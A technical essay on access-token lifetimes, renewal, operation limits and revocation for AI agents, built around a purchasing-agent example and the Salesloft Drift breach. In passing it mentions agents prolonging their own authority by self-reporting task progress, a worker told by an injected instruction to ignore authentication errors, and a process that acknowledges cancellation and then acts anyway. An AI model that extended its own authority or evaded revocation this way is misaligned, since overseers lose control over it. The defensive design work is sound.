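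Key binding protects against copied tokens, but not against an intruder who takes over the agent's machine. Even if special hardware keeps the private key from leaving the machine, the intruder can still have the hardware sign orders. Key binding also does not help with the contractor's program that received a token by mistake, because the server would have tied that token to the contractor's own key. When tokens are not bound to keys, short lifetimes are also most useful against copying.

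Carleton has not yet decided how to bind the grants in the exploratory draft. In the draft's simplest form, the agent doesn't have to authenticate separately when it presents a grant, so a thief who copies one has up to five minutes to exchange it for an access token, which may last much longer than the grant.

### What a renewal should check

At each renewal, the issuer can refuse to extend the agent's access, but it has to base that decision on something other than the expiring credential. Otherwise the ten-day standing grant yields 240 one-hour tokens in a row, which are equivalent to a single ten-day credential for both the contractor's program and an intruder who has taken over the agent. The one-hour limit then hinders only a thief who copied one access token and cannot renew it.

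The server should at least check whether the task is still open. Artis (2026), in *Ephemeral Agent Credentialing*, observes that an agent may run for only a few minutes while its credentials last fifteen, and proposes binding credentials to tasks so that "authority expires when the work ends". SPIRE can detect whether a process is still running but not whether it has finished its job, so an idle agent that nobody has shut down will keep collecting SVIDs. To bind credentials to tasks, the manufacturer would have to connect its authorization server to whatever system records that the spare parts have been ordered. It would also have to decide who may mark a task as finished, since an agent that reports on its own progress can prolong its own authority.

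The program should also be the one the manufacturer approved. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes a short-lived identity tied to verifiable claims, such as the signature of the agent's current code and model. The platform would check these claims at every critical operation, and could do the same at every renewal. If the code has changed since approval, the renewal fails until someone approves the new version. The method is weaker when the model runs on another company's servers, because the manufacturer may know only the name of the version it requested. It also misses changes that don't alter the code, such as someone planting false instructions in the agent's memory.

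Finally, the new token should permit no more than the old one and no more than the standing grant now allows. If the head of purchasing cuts the spending limit to €500, a server that reads the current grant will issue the new limit at the next renewal, but one that copies the old token's fields will keep issuing the old limit for days. An agent that needs more than its grant allows needs new approval from the head of purchasing. Kasselman and colleagues do not consider a click in the agent's own window sufficient. The authorization server must record the approval itself, for instance by sending a request to the head of purchasing's phone.

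The July text of AIMS supports this kind of checking but requires little of it. The platform is expected to assess an agent's posture at each issue and renewal, but the text leaves the choice of signals open and does not mention whether the task is finished. Sheffer also asked the editors to add a step for withdrawing credentials, even if the platform only stopped renewing them when the agent was terminated. The text still has only two phases, initial provisioning and renewal. Another of Sheffer's suggestions was to attach fresh evidence about the agent to individual messages, which in high-risk settings would catch a change before the next renewal.

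Any of these checks can fail. A clerk may forget to close a task, or an administrator may approve a bad version of the program. A limit on renewals ends the agent's authority even then. The limit can be a number of renewals or a fixed end time. If the server allows eight renewals of a one-hour token, an agent that renews at the last moment has access for nine hours, but one that renews every thirty minutes has access for only five. A fixed end time is more predictable because it doesn't depend on when the agent renews. The ten-day grant in Watson's example has a fixed end time.

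The limit has to apply to the task or the grant. If it applies only to a series of tokens, an agent that can authenticate with its SVID will reach the limit, authenticate again and start a new series. But under a strict limit, an agent working overnight may run out of time when nobody is awake to approve more. At the July meeting, the IETF working group discussed a proposal to let agents access a user's data when the user cannot be contacted, without giving the agents refresh tokens. Participants disagreed about whether existing OAuth work already covers this problem.

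### How renewal fails

In their draft, Kasselman and colleagues credit short-lived credentials with "removing the risks of downtime as a result of credential expiry". This is fair if the risk is that somebody forgets to renew a certificate once a year. Software can renew credentials automatically every half hour, and if it is badly configured, the operator will find out on the first day. But the agent now needs a working issuer all day, and Kasselman and colleagues do not count this dependence as a risk of expiry. Carleton is more careful, recommending that lifetimes be "as short as system availability constraints allow".

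The effect of an issuer outage depends on how much time the agents' credentials have left when it begins. SPIRE normally renews an SVID about halfway through its lifetime, so one-hour credentials have between 30 and 60 minutes left at any moment. If renewals are spread evenly and the issuer fails for 45 minutes, half of the agents keep working throughout and the other half stop for up to 15 minutes. The average loss across all agents is just under four minutes. Five-minute credentials have between two and a half and five minutes left, so every agent stops within five minutes of the failure, and the average loss is about 41 minutes.

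So the claim holds only for brief outages. Even then, it fails for an agent that starts during the outage, because that agent has no earlier credential to use. A company that starts a new agent for every task would notice even a short interruption, whatever credential lifetime it had chosen.

An issuer outage is easy to miss at first because agents continue to place orders after renewals fail, until their credentials expire. An alarm based only on refused orders will therefore go off too late. An alarm that goes off when the credentials' remaining lifetime falls below its usual minimum gives earlier warning. Operators can also blame the wrong component. If SPIRE fails while the authorization server is still running, agents can keep getting access tokens until their SVIDs expire. They then lose access to the authorization server, which will look broken even though it is working normally.

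Clock errors cause a different pattern. If the supplier's clock is six minutes fast, every five-minute token will appear to have expired before it arrives. Renewing the token won't help, although a badly written agent may keep trying. If one supplier refuses new tokens that others accept, that supplier's clock is probably wrong. If all suppliers refuse them, the issuer's clock is more likely to be wrong. A slow clock at the supplier is harder to spot because it mostly causes the supplier to accept tokens for too long, which doesn't make orders fail. Many services allow a small margin for clock differences. A one-minute margin adds less than 2% to the life of a one-hour token but 20% to that of a five-minute token.

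Renewals can also overload an otherwise healthy issuer. If a scheduled job starts 9,000 agents at 09:00, and each renews its one-hour credential halfway through, the issuer will receive 9,000 requests at 09:30 and again at 10:00. Renewals will be slow or fail at each spike. Spread over the half hour, the same requests would arrive at five per second. Adding a random delay to each agent's schedule prevents these spikes, and Microsoft varies the lifetime of its access tokens for the same reason. Random delays also matter after an outage, when all the waiting agents would otherwise try to renew at once and might bring the issuer down again.

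A token that expires in the middle of a purchase can cause problems for the manufacturer. Suppose the agent reserves 400 bolts at 11:59, its token expires at noon, and the supplier refuses the confirmation at 12:01. The supplier is holding bolts that nobody has bought, and if the agent restarts the purchase with a new token, it may reserve another 400. To prevent this, the component that holds the credentials should renew the token and repeat only the refused step, using the same order number so that the supplier can recognize the order. It can also check before starting a purchase that the token will last long enough to finish it.

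None of this works if the server refuses the renewal on purpose, for example because someone has closed the task. The agent then can't confirm or cancel the reservation, because both require a valid token. The manufacturer can give the agent one last token that permits only cancellations, or leave the reservation for a person to clear up.

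## Choosing how long a credential should last

A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen token, but it also gives the issuer less time to recover from an outage before tokens expire. The usual one-hour default for access tokens isn't based on how fast an agent acts or how much damage one action can do. To choose a better lifetime, the manufacturer first needs to know how long misuse can continue.

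### Two limits on exposure

Suppose a thief copies the purchasing agent's access token from a log file but cannot renew it. The copy works for at most one lifetime, even if nobody notices the theft, and usually for less, because part of the token's lifetime has already passed. If the agent renews at 75% of the lifetime and the thief copies the current token at a random moment, between 25% and 100% of the lifetime remains, or 62.5% on average. For a one-hour token, the average is 37.5 minutes.

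An intruder who takes over the whole agent can also renew its credentials. The intruder keeps the agent's authority until someone detects the problem and stops the renewals, and then for up to one more credential lifetime, because the agent may have renewed just before the server cut it off. The end of the standing grant also limits the total time, but with a ten-day grant this may not help much.

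A shorter lifetime therefore helps far more against a copied token than against a hijacked agent. Suppose the manufacturer needs two hours to notice a problem and stop renewals. Cutting the lifetime from one hour to five minutes reduces a copied token's maximum exposure from 60 minutes to 5. A hijacked agent's maximum exposure falls only from 180 minutes to 125, and a one-minute lifetime would still leave 121.

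Both limits hold only if no token outlasts the one it came from. If the agent can exchange a token in its last minute for a new one with a full lifetime, the lifetimes add up. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) rules this out by requiring that a delegated credential's lifetime never exceed its parent's. To enforce this, the issuer should compare end times. If it compares only durations, it could exchange a one-hour token with a minute left for another one-hour token, which would expire 59 minutes after the first.

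### An agent that acts twice a second

South describes an agent that adjusts an advertising budget and makes hundreds of calls in a few seconds. The table assumes a slower agent, which acts twice a second and renews each token after 75% of its lifetime. The third column is for a hijacked agent whose owner takes 30 minutes to detect the hijacking and then responds immediately.

| Control | Maximum actions after the decision to revoke | Total with 30 minutes' detection | Minimum margin for an issuer outage |
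|---|---|---|---|
| 1-hour lifetime | 7,200 | 10,800 | 15 min |
| 15-minute lifetime | 1,800 | 5,400 | 3 min 45 s |
| 5-minute lifetime | 600 | 4,200 | 75 s |
| 1-minute lifetime | 120 | 3,720 | 15 s |
| Revocation with a 5-second delay | 10 | 3,610 | Depends on the lifetime |

The outage margin is the last quarter of a credential's lifetime, because that is all the agent has left if the issuer fails just before a renewal. With one-minute tokens the margin is 15 seconds, so a 20-second outage could stop some agents.

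Shortening a credential's lifetime below five minutes does little to contain a hijacked agent, because the agent takes most of its actions, 3,600 of them, before anyone detects the hijacking. Replacing a five-minute expiry with five-second revocation reduces the total number of actions by 14%. Detecting the hijacking in 15 minutes instead of 30 would prevent 1,800 actions, or 43% of the total.

Exposure and outage margin are both proportional to the lifetime. At two actions a second, each second of margin adds eight actions of exposure if the agent renews at 75% of the lifetime, but only four if it renews halfway through. A company that needs a 15-minute margin can therefore use a 30-minute token renewed halfway through instead of a one-hour token renewed after 45 minutes. This halves the maximum exposure to 3,600 actions but triples the number of renewals, and of log entries if the company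 logs every credential.

Revocation allows both low exposure and a long margin. A one-hour token with working five-second revocation allows ten actions after the decision to revoke and leaves at least 15 minutes for an outage. But if the revocation message doesn't arrive, the limit returns to 7,200 actions. A company with revocation should still choose a lifetime it could accept if revocation failed.

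### Limiting the number of operations

*The Bureaucracy of Speed*, by Vladyslav Parakhin, a data engineer at the identity company Okta, proposes limiting how many operations a credential allows instead of how long it lasts. Computer processors keep copies of values from memory, and a copy becomes out of date when another processor changes the original. Parakhin treats a token the same way, as a copy of a permission that becomes out of date when the issuer withdraws the permission. The paper compares four ways of handling outdated tokens by the maximum number of unauthorized operations each allows after the decision to revoke.

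| Method | Maximum unauthorized operations |
|---|---|
| Expiry | Rate × lifetime |
| Pushed revocation, where the issuer sends out a cancellation | Rate × network delay |
| Periodic checks with the issuer | Rate × (network delay + interval between checks) |
| Operation limit | *n*, whatever the rate |

Under an operation limit, each credential allows *n* operations, after which the agent has to get a new one. If the agent has used *k* of them when the issuer decides to revoke, it can perform at most *n* − *k* more before the issuer refuses to renew. A faster agent reaches the limit sooner but can't exceed it. A rate limit, by contrast, slows the agent down but leaves its credential valid.

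Parakhin tested the four methods in a simulation that measures time in abstract steps called ticks, running each method ten times in each of three scenarios. In the first, a single agent that synchronizes customer records performs 100 operations per tick, and the issuer revokes its credential at the start. In the second, a bank revokes authority that has passed down a three-level chain of agents, where each agent has a 50% chance of acting in any tick. In the third, an agent suddenly speeds up to 12 operations per tick, and a monitoring system revokes its credential automatically. The table gives the average number of unauthorized operations.

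| Scenario | Expiry | Pushed revocation | Periodic checks | Operation limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records | 6,000 | 500 | 2,400 | 50 |
| Bank | 29.9 | 14.9 | 35.3 | 32.3 |
| Sudden speed-up | 2,950.8 | 108.0 | 10.8 | 16.0 |

Parakhin's main result is a 120-fold reduction in the maximum number of operations in the first scenario, from 6,000 to 50, but this depends heavily on the settings. The time-limited credential lasted 60 ticks, while an agent performing 100 operations per tick uses up a 50-operation credential in half a tick. The agent therefore has to renew 120 times as often, and a time-limited credential lasting half a tick would have had the same maximum of 50. The formula and simulation match exactly, which is unsurprising at a constant rate. For periodic checks, they match because Parakhin used a network delay of one tick. The scenario's stated delay was five ticks,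 which would give 2,800 operations.

The bank scenario is a fairer comparison. The operation limit was 60, which an agent acting in half of all ticks uses up in about 120 ticks, the same as the lifetime of the time-limited credential. The two methods performed about equally well on average, but the results for the operation limit varied much more, with a standard deviation of 13.0 against 2.6. Pushed revocation did better than either.

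In the speed-up scenario, the time-limited credential never expired, because it lasted 3,000 ticks and the simulation ended after 300. The 184-fold advantage of the operation limit is therefore weak evidence about short-lived credentials. Periodic checks did best because the agent's next check usually came within two ticks, while a pushed revocation took ten ticks to arrive.

At a steady rate, an operation limit is equivalent to a short lifetime, but it still holds when the rate changes. Suppose an agent normally places one order a minute, and the manufacturer considers 60 false orders tolerable. At that rate, a one-hour token and a 60-order token both meet the target. If a thief places 100 orders a second, the one-hour token allows 360,000 orders, while the 60-order token still allows 60.

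Parakhin concludes that agents performing more than about ten operations a second should not hold time-limited credentials. This threshold does not follow from the simulations, which measure time in ticks that have no fixed length in seconds. At ten operations a second, a credential limited to 50 operations lasts as long as one limited to five seconds. The agent depends equally on the issuer with either credential, and few issuers could guarantee to recover from every outage within a second or two.

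### Who keeps the count

South also recommends operation limits, arguing that time-based expiry is "ill-suited for high-velocity agents". The concern is that an agent may have passed tokens to other agents, with no reliable way to tell everyone that those tokens are no longer valid. Revocation may therefore arrive late, but the company can still set in advance how many operations each token allows.

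A limit on the number of operations requires a counter, and the agent can't be trusted to keep the count, since an intruder who took over the agent would ignore it. Expiry needs no counter, so a hundred suppliers can enforce the same end time without exchanging messages.

Credentials can work even with very short time limits. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes that a parent agent sign a dated message, called a heartbeat, every ten seconds. Its sub-agents must attach a recent heartbeat whenever they prove their identity. The relying party checks the signature with a public key it has already stored, and the date with its own clock. After an operator shuts down the parent, the sub-agents lose access within 40 seconds, compared with up to an hour for ordinary OAuth tokens. But a network failure that stops the heartbeats also cuts off the sub-agents, and the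 scheme depends on reasonably accurate clocks.

If a token is valid with only one relying party, that party can count the token's uses itself. In *SAGA* (2025), a system for controlling contact between agents, the agent receiving requests issues a token with an expiry time and a maximum number of requests, and checks both limits on every request. Once either limit is reached, the calling agent has to go back to a central provider for a one-time key before it can get another token.

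A moderate limit on requests per token spreads the time spent returning to the provider over many requests. The calling agent returns once for each full or partial batch of requests, which takes one network round trip plus about 7 milliseconds of cryptography. If the round trip takes 100 milliseconds, a limit of one request per token adds 107 milliseconds to every request, while a limit of ten adds about 11 on average. In tests with a limit of ten, *SAGA* added 0.165 seconds to tasks that took the language models between 27 and 364 seconds.

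Operation limits are harder to enforce when several relying parties accept the same token. If ten suppliers each allow 50 orders, a thief can place 500. To enforce a single limit of 50, every supplier would have to check a shared counter before accepting an order. But a supplier that contacts a central service for every order could also check for revocation at the same time. Operation limits are therefore most useful where a single relying party can keep the count itself and revocation is slow or unreliable.

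### How renewals and extra agents multiply a limit

Parakhin's limit of *n* operations applies to each credential after the decision to revoke. Before that decision, a hijacked agent can keep renewing its credential, so a 50-operation token renewed 20 times allows 1,050 operations. *SAGA* limits the total by giving each calling agent a budget of one-time keys. With 15 keys and 10 requests per token, the agent can make at most 150 requests before the owner of the receiving agent has to approve more.

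Extra agents cause the same problem. In *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), an agent that may spend 100 units creates two successors. If each inherits the full limit, together they can spend 200 without breaking a rule. Zhu and Wang instead divide the original agent's unspent budget between the successors. Restoring an earlier version of an agent doesn't restore money it has already spent. The same rule makes sense for renewals, so if the purchasing agent has €1,200 left, its next token should allow €1,200, not the original amount.

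Agents that share a limit also have to avoid using the same part of it twice. If two agents both read that €1,000 remains and each places an order for €800, they overspend by €600. Khan's *Token Budgets* (2026) collected 63 reports of agents exceeding their budgets for running language models, and 11 described this kind of conflict between agents working in parallel. In Khan's tests, agents overspent in all 30 runs with an unprotected counter, but in none of the 30 runs with a counter that only one agent at a time could check and update. The reports can't show how common the problem is, because Khan searched specifically for overruns.

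*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) recommends checking the remaining amount and reserving part of it in a single step that no other agent can interrupt. If an order then times out, the amount should stay reserved until the supplier confirms what happened, because the order may have gone through. Repeating the order under its original number is a less reliable safeguard with AI agents than with ordinary software, because an agent may respond to a timeout by splitting the order or trying another tool, and the new request would not match the old one.

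### Limits on value and scope

Even an accurate count of operations does not measure harm. Parakhin acknowledges that an attacker could choose the most damaging operations within the limit. One large payment may do more harm than a thousand stock queries, so a lifetime that allows only ten actions can still be too long.

The next table compares four limits on the purchasing agent, assuming that a thief can place two orders a second, each for up to €5,000.

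| Limit | Example | What the thief could still do | Who keeps count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Token lasts five minutes | Place 600 orders worth €3 million | Nobody |
| Operations | Token allows 50 orders | Place 50 orders worth €250,000 | The supplier |
| Scope | Only fasteners, delivered only to the factory | Order unwanted fasteners, but not steal them by redirecting the delivery | Nobody |
| Total value | €5,000 for the whole grant | Spend €5,000 | Whoever approves every order |

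A limit on total value caps the financial loss most directly, and it holds however many tokens the agent obtains. But it needs a reliable shared count and works only for harm that has a price, and a leaked customer list has no obvious price. Scope limits need no count and can prevent some kinds of harm altogether, but they let the agent repeat any action within scope without limit.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) combines limits on scope with several running totals, including one for irreversible actions and one for how much of the company's systems a failure could affect. A service outside the language model updates the totals before each action, and sub-agents inherit what their parent has already used. The design also blocks harmful combinations of actions, such as reading a confidential file and then sending an email, even if the agent has permission for each step.

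Muruaga tested the design by inserting harmful actions directly into an agent's work, as if an attacker already controlled its model. On AgentDojo, a standard set of tests, attempts to send data out succeeded in 75 to 100% of cases without the design, depending on the type of task, and in none with it. Checking each action against the declared task reduced the success rate of manipulation, such as unwanted changes to data, from 90.5% to 12.1%. The design also blocked some legitimate work, reducing task completion by 8.6 and 13.9 percentage points in two settings. It does not check the details of each action, so if purchases were allowed, it could let through a €420 order that had been changed to €4,200. A purchasing agent would still need a separate limit on order value.

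### Setting a lifetime

The manufacturer can work out a credential's lifetime from the agent's maximum rate of action, the most damage a single action can do, the time it takes to detect a problem and stop renewals, and the longest issuer outage the agent has to survive. It also has to decide how much it is prepared to lose.

1. **Start with the worst single action.** If one action could cost more than the acceptable loss, no lifetime is short enough. The action needs a lower limit or separate approval from a person.
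2. **Find the highest rate the supplier would accept.** The agent's usual rate is misleading because an intruder may act much faster. If the supplier enforces a rate limit, use that.
3. **Measure detection time.** A practice incident gives a better estimate than the promised response time of a monitoring service.
4. **Calculate the longest acceptable lifetime.** Divide the acceptable loss by the maximum loss per minute, then subtract the detection time. For a token that a thief can copy but not renew, there is no need to subtract it.
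5. **Calculate the shortest workable lifetime.** Divide the outage the agent has to survive by the fraction of the lifetime left at renewal. If the agent renews at 75%, this means multiplying the outage by four.
6. **Choose a lifetime between the two results.** If the shortest workable lifetime exceeds the longest acceptable one, change something else.

Suppose the supplier accepts at most 12 orders an hour from the agent, each for up to €500. An intruder could cost the manufacturer €6,000 an hour, or €100 a minute. If the manufacturer will accept a loss of €10,000, misuse can last 100 minutes. With 30 minutes for detection, the token can last at most 70 minutes. It has to last at least 60 minutes to cover a 15-minute outage. A one-hour token meets both limits, with a maximum loss of about €9,000.

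If the order limit rises to €5,000, no lifetime is acceptable. The intruder could place six orders, worth €30,000 in total, before anyone noticed, and even a one-second token would not keep the loss below €10,000. The manufacturer could require approval for orders above €500 or cap the total value of the grant. With a firm cap of €10,000, expiry no longer has to limit the loss, and the manufacturer can give more weight to outages when choosing the lifetime.

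Detection time is probably the hardest of these quantities to estimate. *Optional Traps* (2026) describes a small test in which a system offered attacking agents a false credential and revoked their access as soon as they used it. The system caught three agents 39, 54 and 59 seconds after making the offer, and refused their 58 later requests. But a thief who already has a working token has no reason to try the false credential. In another trial, a legitimate agent ignored the correct credential in its instructions, tried the false one and lost its access. A company that plans around a one-minute detection time should expect some false alarms and some thieves who never use the false credential.

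Some tasks also need a longer minimum lifetime. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes five-minute tokens as practical if transactions finish quickly, but notes that renewals add delay. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that rapid expiry is poorly suited to long-running agents. Automatic renewal solves much of this problem, but only while the agent can reach its issuer. An agent that regularly loses contact for an hour needs a token with more than an hour left whenever the connection drops, so the manufacturer should treat these disconnections as outages in the fifth step.

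Even with the lower limits of 12 orders an hour and €500 an order, the contractor's program that received a token by mistake could have spent €11,000 in the 110 minutes between its first false order and the discovery of the mistake. Faster detection or a cap on total spending would have helped the manufacturer more than any change to the token's lifetime.

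## What expiry leaves running and when to revoke

When the purchasing agent's token expires, the supplier stops accepting new requests that carry it. Work the agent has already started can continue, and the permission behind the token can remain in place. The table lists what could still cost the manufacturer money in the afternoon if a hijacked agent's token expires at noon.

| What remains | What can happen after noon | What ends it |
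|---|---|---|
| Standing grant and refresh token | The agent exchanges the refresh token for a new access token | The authorization server cancels the grant |
| Derived token | A courier accepts a token that the supplier's delivery program obtained at 11:50 | Its own expiry, or a cancellation that reaches the courier |
| Open connection | The supplier checked the token when the agent connected at 11:30 and does not check again | The supplier closes the connection |
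| Queued job | At 14:00 a program processes an order that the queue accepted at 11:58 | A check just before the program carries out the order |
| Reservation | A delayed confirmation turns a hold on 400 bolts into a sale | The supplier releases the hold |
| Scheduled task | A monthly order runs again on the first | Someone deletes the schedule |

The refresh token is the most useful of these to a thief, because it can produce new access tokens until the grant ends. Some servers therefore replace the refresh token at every exchange. If an old one is used again, the server treats this as a sign of theft and can cancel the grant. But the server can detect the theft only after both the thief and the agent have used the same token, so if the agent is idle over a weekend, the thief may have access until Monday. The server may also cancel the grant of an honest agent that loses the server's reply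 and tries again with the old token.

Open connections are easy to overlook because the supplier has already checked the token once. The simplest fix is to close each connection when its token expires and let the agent reconnect with a new one.

Derived tokens cause trouble mainly when someone revokes the parent token early. If the parent expires at noon and no derived token outlasts it, they all stop working by noon, but revoking the parent at 11:15 may leave the derived tokens valid until they expire. Zhu and Wang describe an agent that is offline when the operator revokes its ancestor's authority. If a copy of the agent's grant is presented later, it still looks valid to a relying party that checks only the grant. Their design checks the whole chain of delegation just before each action takes effect.

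### The Salesloft Drift breach

A breach in August 2025 shows how much depends on which tokens a thief holds. Salesloft runs Drift, which powers an AI chatbot that many companies have on their websites. Customers could connect Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their sales and support records. As SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) explains, Salesloft held the OAuth tokens for these connections, so anyone who broke into its cloud could also reach its customers' Salesforce data.

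The intruders began by accessing Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, from March to June 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025). They then entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took customers' OAuth tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's own account (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), describes how the intruders used the tokens to export large amounts of data from Salesforce. The exports had started by 8 August and continued until at least 18 August. The intruders searched the data for more credentials, including passwords and long-term Amazon access keys.

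On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. In a notice that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift, which would invalidate their old tokens, but did not mention that anyone had stolen them (Krebs on Security, 2025). Two customers, Cloudflare and Workday, learned of the problem on 23 August. Workday itself disconnected Drift and invalidated its tokens.

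Cloudflare put the number of affected organizations in the hundreds, and SC Media reported more than 700. By September only 22 companies had publicly confirmed that the breach affected them, but many more victims probably made no announcement.

Larsen and colleagues do not give the age or lifetime of the stolen tokens. Since the misuse went on for at least ten days, the thieves must have had long-lived tokens or some way to get new ones. If they had copied only access tokens, a one-hour lifetime would have cut each customer's exposure to an hour per stolen token. If they also had refresh tokens and whatever secret Drift used to exchange them, they could have renewed their access every hour until 20 August, and short access tokens would have done almost nothing to reduce the exposure. Salesloft revoked both kinds of token, but this does not show which the thieves had, because revoking both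 would have been prudent either way.

Google's advice to customers included setting time limits on Salesforce sessions, and Salesloft later shortened sessions on its internal systems. Both steps reduce what a thief can do with a copied session, but neither ends a standing grant.

Even the revocation on 20 August was incomplete. The thieves had also taken tokens for Drift Email, a separate connection to Google's office software, and on 9 August they used them to read email from a very small number of accounts. Google confirmed this on 28 August and then revoked those tokens, eight days after the Salesforce ones. Cancelling Drift's tokens also had no effect on any Amazon keys that the thieves found in customers' support records, so each customer had to search its own data for such keys and replace them.

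### An order that outlives its token

In the Drift case, the thieves still held credentials. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, published by Zhu and Wang in September 2026, considers what can happen when nobody holds them. In its counterexample, adapted here to the purchasing agent, the agent reserves 400 bolts and places an order in the supplier's queue, which stores orders until a worker program is ready for them. The manufacturer then discovers a problem and stops the agent. The task system confirms the cancellation, the authorization server revokes the token, and the agent's process exits. An hour later, the worker takes the order from the queue and turns the reservation into a sale. It doesn't check the token, because the supplier did so when the order arrived.

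All three signs that the agent had stopped were accurate. The confirmation meant that the task system had received the stop request, which in the common agent protocols does not guarantee that all the underlying work will stop. The revocation ended one token and the exit ended one process, but none of the three affected an order that the queue had already accepted.

The manufacturer could ask the supplier to shut down the worker, but the worker may also be processing orders for the maintenance department under a separate grant. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026) examine this problem in *VERA* for agents that delegate to one another. They draw each delegation as an arrow and assume that an agent may act as long as at least one unbroken path leads to it from a trusted starting point. Revoking a delegation should then stop exactly the agents that lose their last path. Stopping every downstream agent would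 also stop a shared agent that still has another path, and stopping only the agents inside one company would miss a partner's agent that depended on the same delegation.

They replayed 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. Thirteen contained an agent with more than one source of authority, and eight shared an agent across organizational boundaries. These results show that ordinary agent software can produce such sharing, but not how common it is in practice. They also warn programmers to consider multiple withdrawals together. If purchasing and maintenance both withdraw their delegations to the worker, a system that checks each withdrawal separately will find another path each time and leave the worker running.

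Zhu and Wang propose handling the queued order with a check at the point where the supplier accepts the final effect, in this case the sale. Every grant has a version number, and shutting down the agent takes four steps.

1. The authorization server retires the current version and issues nothing more under it.
2. Every program that can make an order final installs a barrier, which rejects any order still relying on the retired version.
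3. The supplier records each order that it accepted before its barrier was in place.
4. Shared work continues only if another current grant is sufficient on its own, and the system explicitly moves the work to that grant without changing the order.

An order can still get through between the first step and the second, so this method has a propagation delay too. It also doesn't reverse a sale made before the barrier. At the end, the system reports that the old authority is closed, that something is still open, or that it cannot tell. A supplier that doesn't answer counts as "cannot tell", however long the manufacturer waits. Zhu and Wang prove that if a supplier offers neither a full list of pending work nor a barrier, no outside observer can do better without sometimes being wrong.

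Zhu and Wang tested the design in 17 cases. In the main ones, a worker process scheduled an action, acknowledged a request to cancel it, and then attempted it anyway. With cancellation alone, the system accepted the late action in both cases. It also accepted the action when the grant's version had been retired without a barrier. With the version retired and a barrier in place, it rejected the action twice, and did so again after a restart and when a second process was working from outdated records. The other cases included missing evidence and actions accepted before the barrier. All 17 results matched the outcomes they had specified, and a separately written checker rejected all 44 falsified records they gave it.

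The tests are good evidence that the program does what its designers intended, but fairly weak evidence about real deployments. They ran locally, the actions were harmless records, and no outside supplier, queue or OAuth server took part. Zhu and Wang argued from definitions that token revocation and process exit are insufficient, but didn't test either case. Real suppliers would have to change their software to install the barrier, and the tests don't show how many would be willing to.

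A manufacturer with a few suppliers under contract could get much of the benefit more simply by having the supplier check, just before shipping, whether the grant that authorized the order is still valid. The check adds one query per order and catches any cancellation made while the order was waiting.

### Authority that lapses without a heartbeat

Revocation usually requires a message to reach someone, but Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials ends access when messages stop. A parent agent signs a dated heartbeat every ten seconds, and its sub-agents must show a recent one with every proof of identity. The operator can therefore stop all the sub-agents by stopping the parent.

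The supplier sends the sub-agent a random number, and the sub-agent signs it together with its latest heartbeat. The supplier checks the heartbeat's age, the parent's signature and the sub-agent's signature. It also checks a hash in the sub-agent's credential that ties the credential to this parent, so it will reject a heartbeat from another parent.

Deochake proves that after the parent stops, its sub-agents can authenticate for no longer than the maximum heartbeat age plus the interval between heartbeats plus the clock error. With the recommended maximum age of 30 seconds and interval of 10 seconds, and a clock error of one second, the limit is 41 seconds. The limit includes the interval because the supplier measures age in whole ten-second periods. A heartbeat from the period that starts at 12:00:00 remains acceptable until 12:00:40. If the parent stops just after signing it, the sub-agents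 have almost 40 seconds left, but if it stops at 12:00:09, they have 31. The longest time Deochake measured with these settings was 39.2 seconds.

In a test with shorter settings, five workers using the language model GPT-4o-mini made about four tool calls a second. After Deochake stopped their parent, workers with heartbeats made 48 more calls in 11.9 seconds and then none. Workers with ordinary one-hour tokens made 175 calls in the 44.7 seconds Deochake watched, and could have continued for most of the hour. In another test, a worker received a malicious instruction to ignore authentication errors and keep going. It made ten attempts, and the service refused them all.

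Deochake reports a 90-fold improvement over OAuth, which is the ratio of a one-hour token lifetime to the 40-second limit. The comparison assumes that nobody revokes the token. Against a five-minute token, the improvement would be 7.5-fold. A supplier that checked every request with the authorization server could refuse a revoked token before either the five minutes or the 40 seconds had passed, as long as the network was working.

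The 40-second limit also depends on keeping the parent's heartbeat key secret. A thief who steals the key can sign new heartbeats until someone tells every supplier to stop trusting it. Deochake recommends keeping the key in secure hardware. The 40 seconds start when the operator stops the parent, so they don't include the time taken to notice the problem. A slow clock at the supplier extends the limit. In a test with a clock 30 seconds behind, it rose to 70 seconds. Like expiry, the method controls only whether an agent can authenticate, so an order already in the supplier's queue will go ahead.

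Stopping a single sub-agent looks less reliable than stopping all of them. Deochake proposes leaving that agent out when the parent distributes heartbeats. But every sub-agent of a parent receives the same heartbeat, so a hijacked one could get a copy from a sibling and keep running. Deochake also suggests giving the underlying tokens a long lifetime, such as 24 hours, because the heartbeats limit how long they can be used. But a supplier that hasn't added the heartbeat check would accept such a token for the full 24 hours.

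Sub-agents also stop when a network failure delays their heartbeats, but occasional losses do little harm. In a simulation where 10% of heartbeats went missing, suppliers refused only 0.15% of legitimate requests. The parent can sign heartbeats in advance to cover a planned disconnection, but those heartbeats will also keep the sub-agents running if the operator has to stop the parent during the disconnection.

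### Four ways to revoke

For most agents, the manufacturer will use one of the more established methods. *Provable Authority* (2026) points out that a token can have a valid signature and be unexpired but still have been revoked. To check that it hasn't been, the supplier needs either a live answer or a recent enough signed statement, and the methods differ in how they supply one.

| Method | Delay after the decision | Cost | When the connection fails |
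|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth revocation request | Almost none at the authorization server; up to the rest of the token's lifetime at a supplier that checks only signatures | One request per cancellation | The token stays valid until a later request succeeds |
| Introspection on each use | Until the next request | One query per request | The supplier must refuse the request or accept it unchecked |
| Status list | Time to publish the list, plus up to one download interval | One download per interval | The supplier relies on its old copy until that becomes too old |
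| Pushed signal | Time for the message to reach every server that checks tokens | One message per cancellation and receiver, plus software to handle it | Servers that miss the message keep accepting the token |

An OAuth revocation request is enough to revoke a refresh token, since only the authorization server accepts refresh tokens. The other three methods are ways to notify the supplier that a self-contained access token has been revoked.

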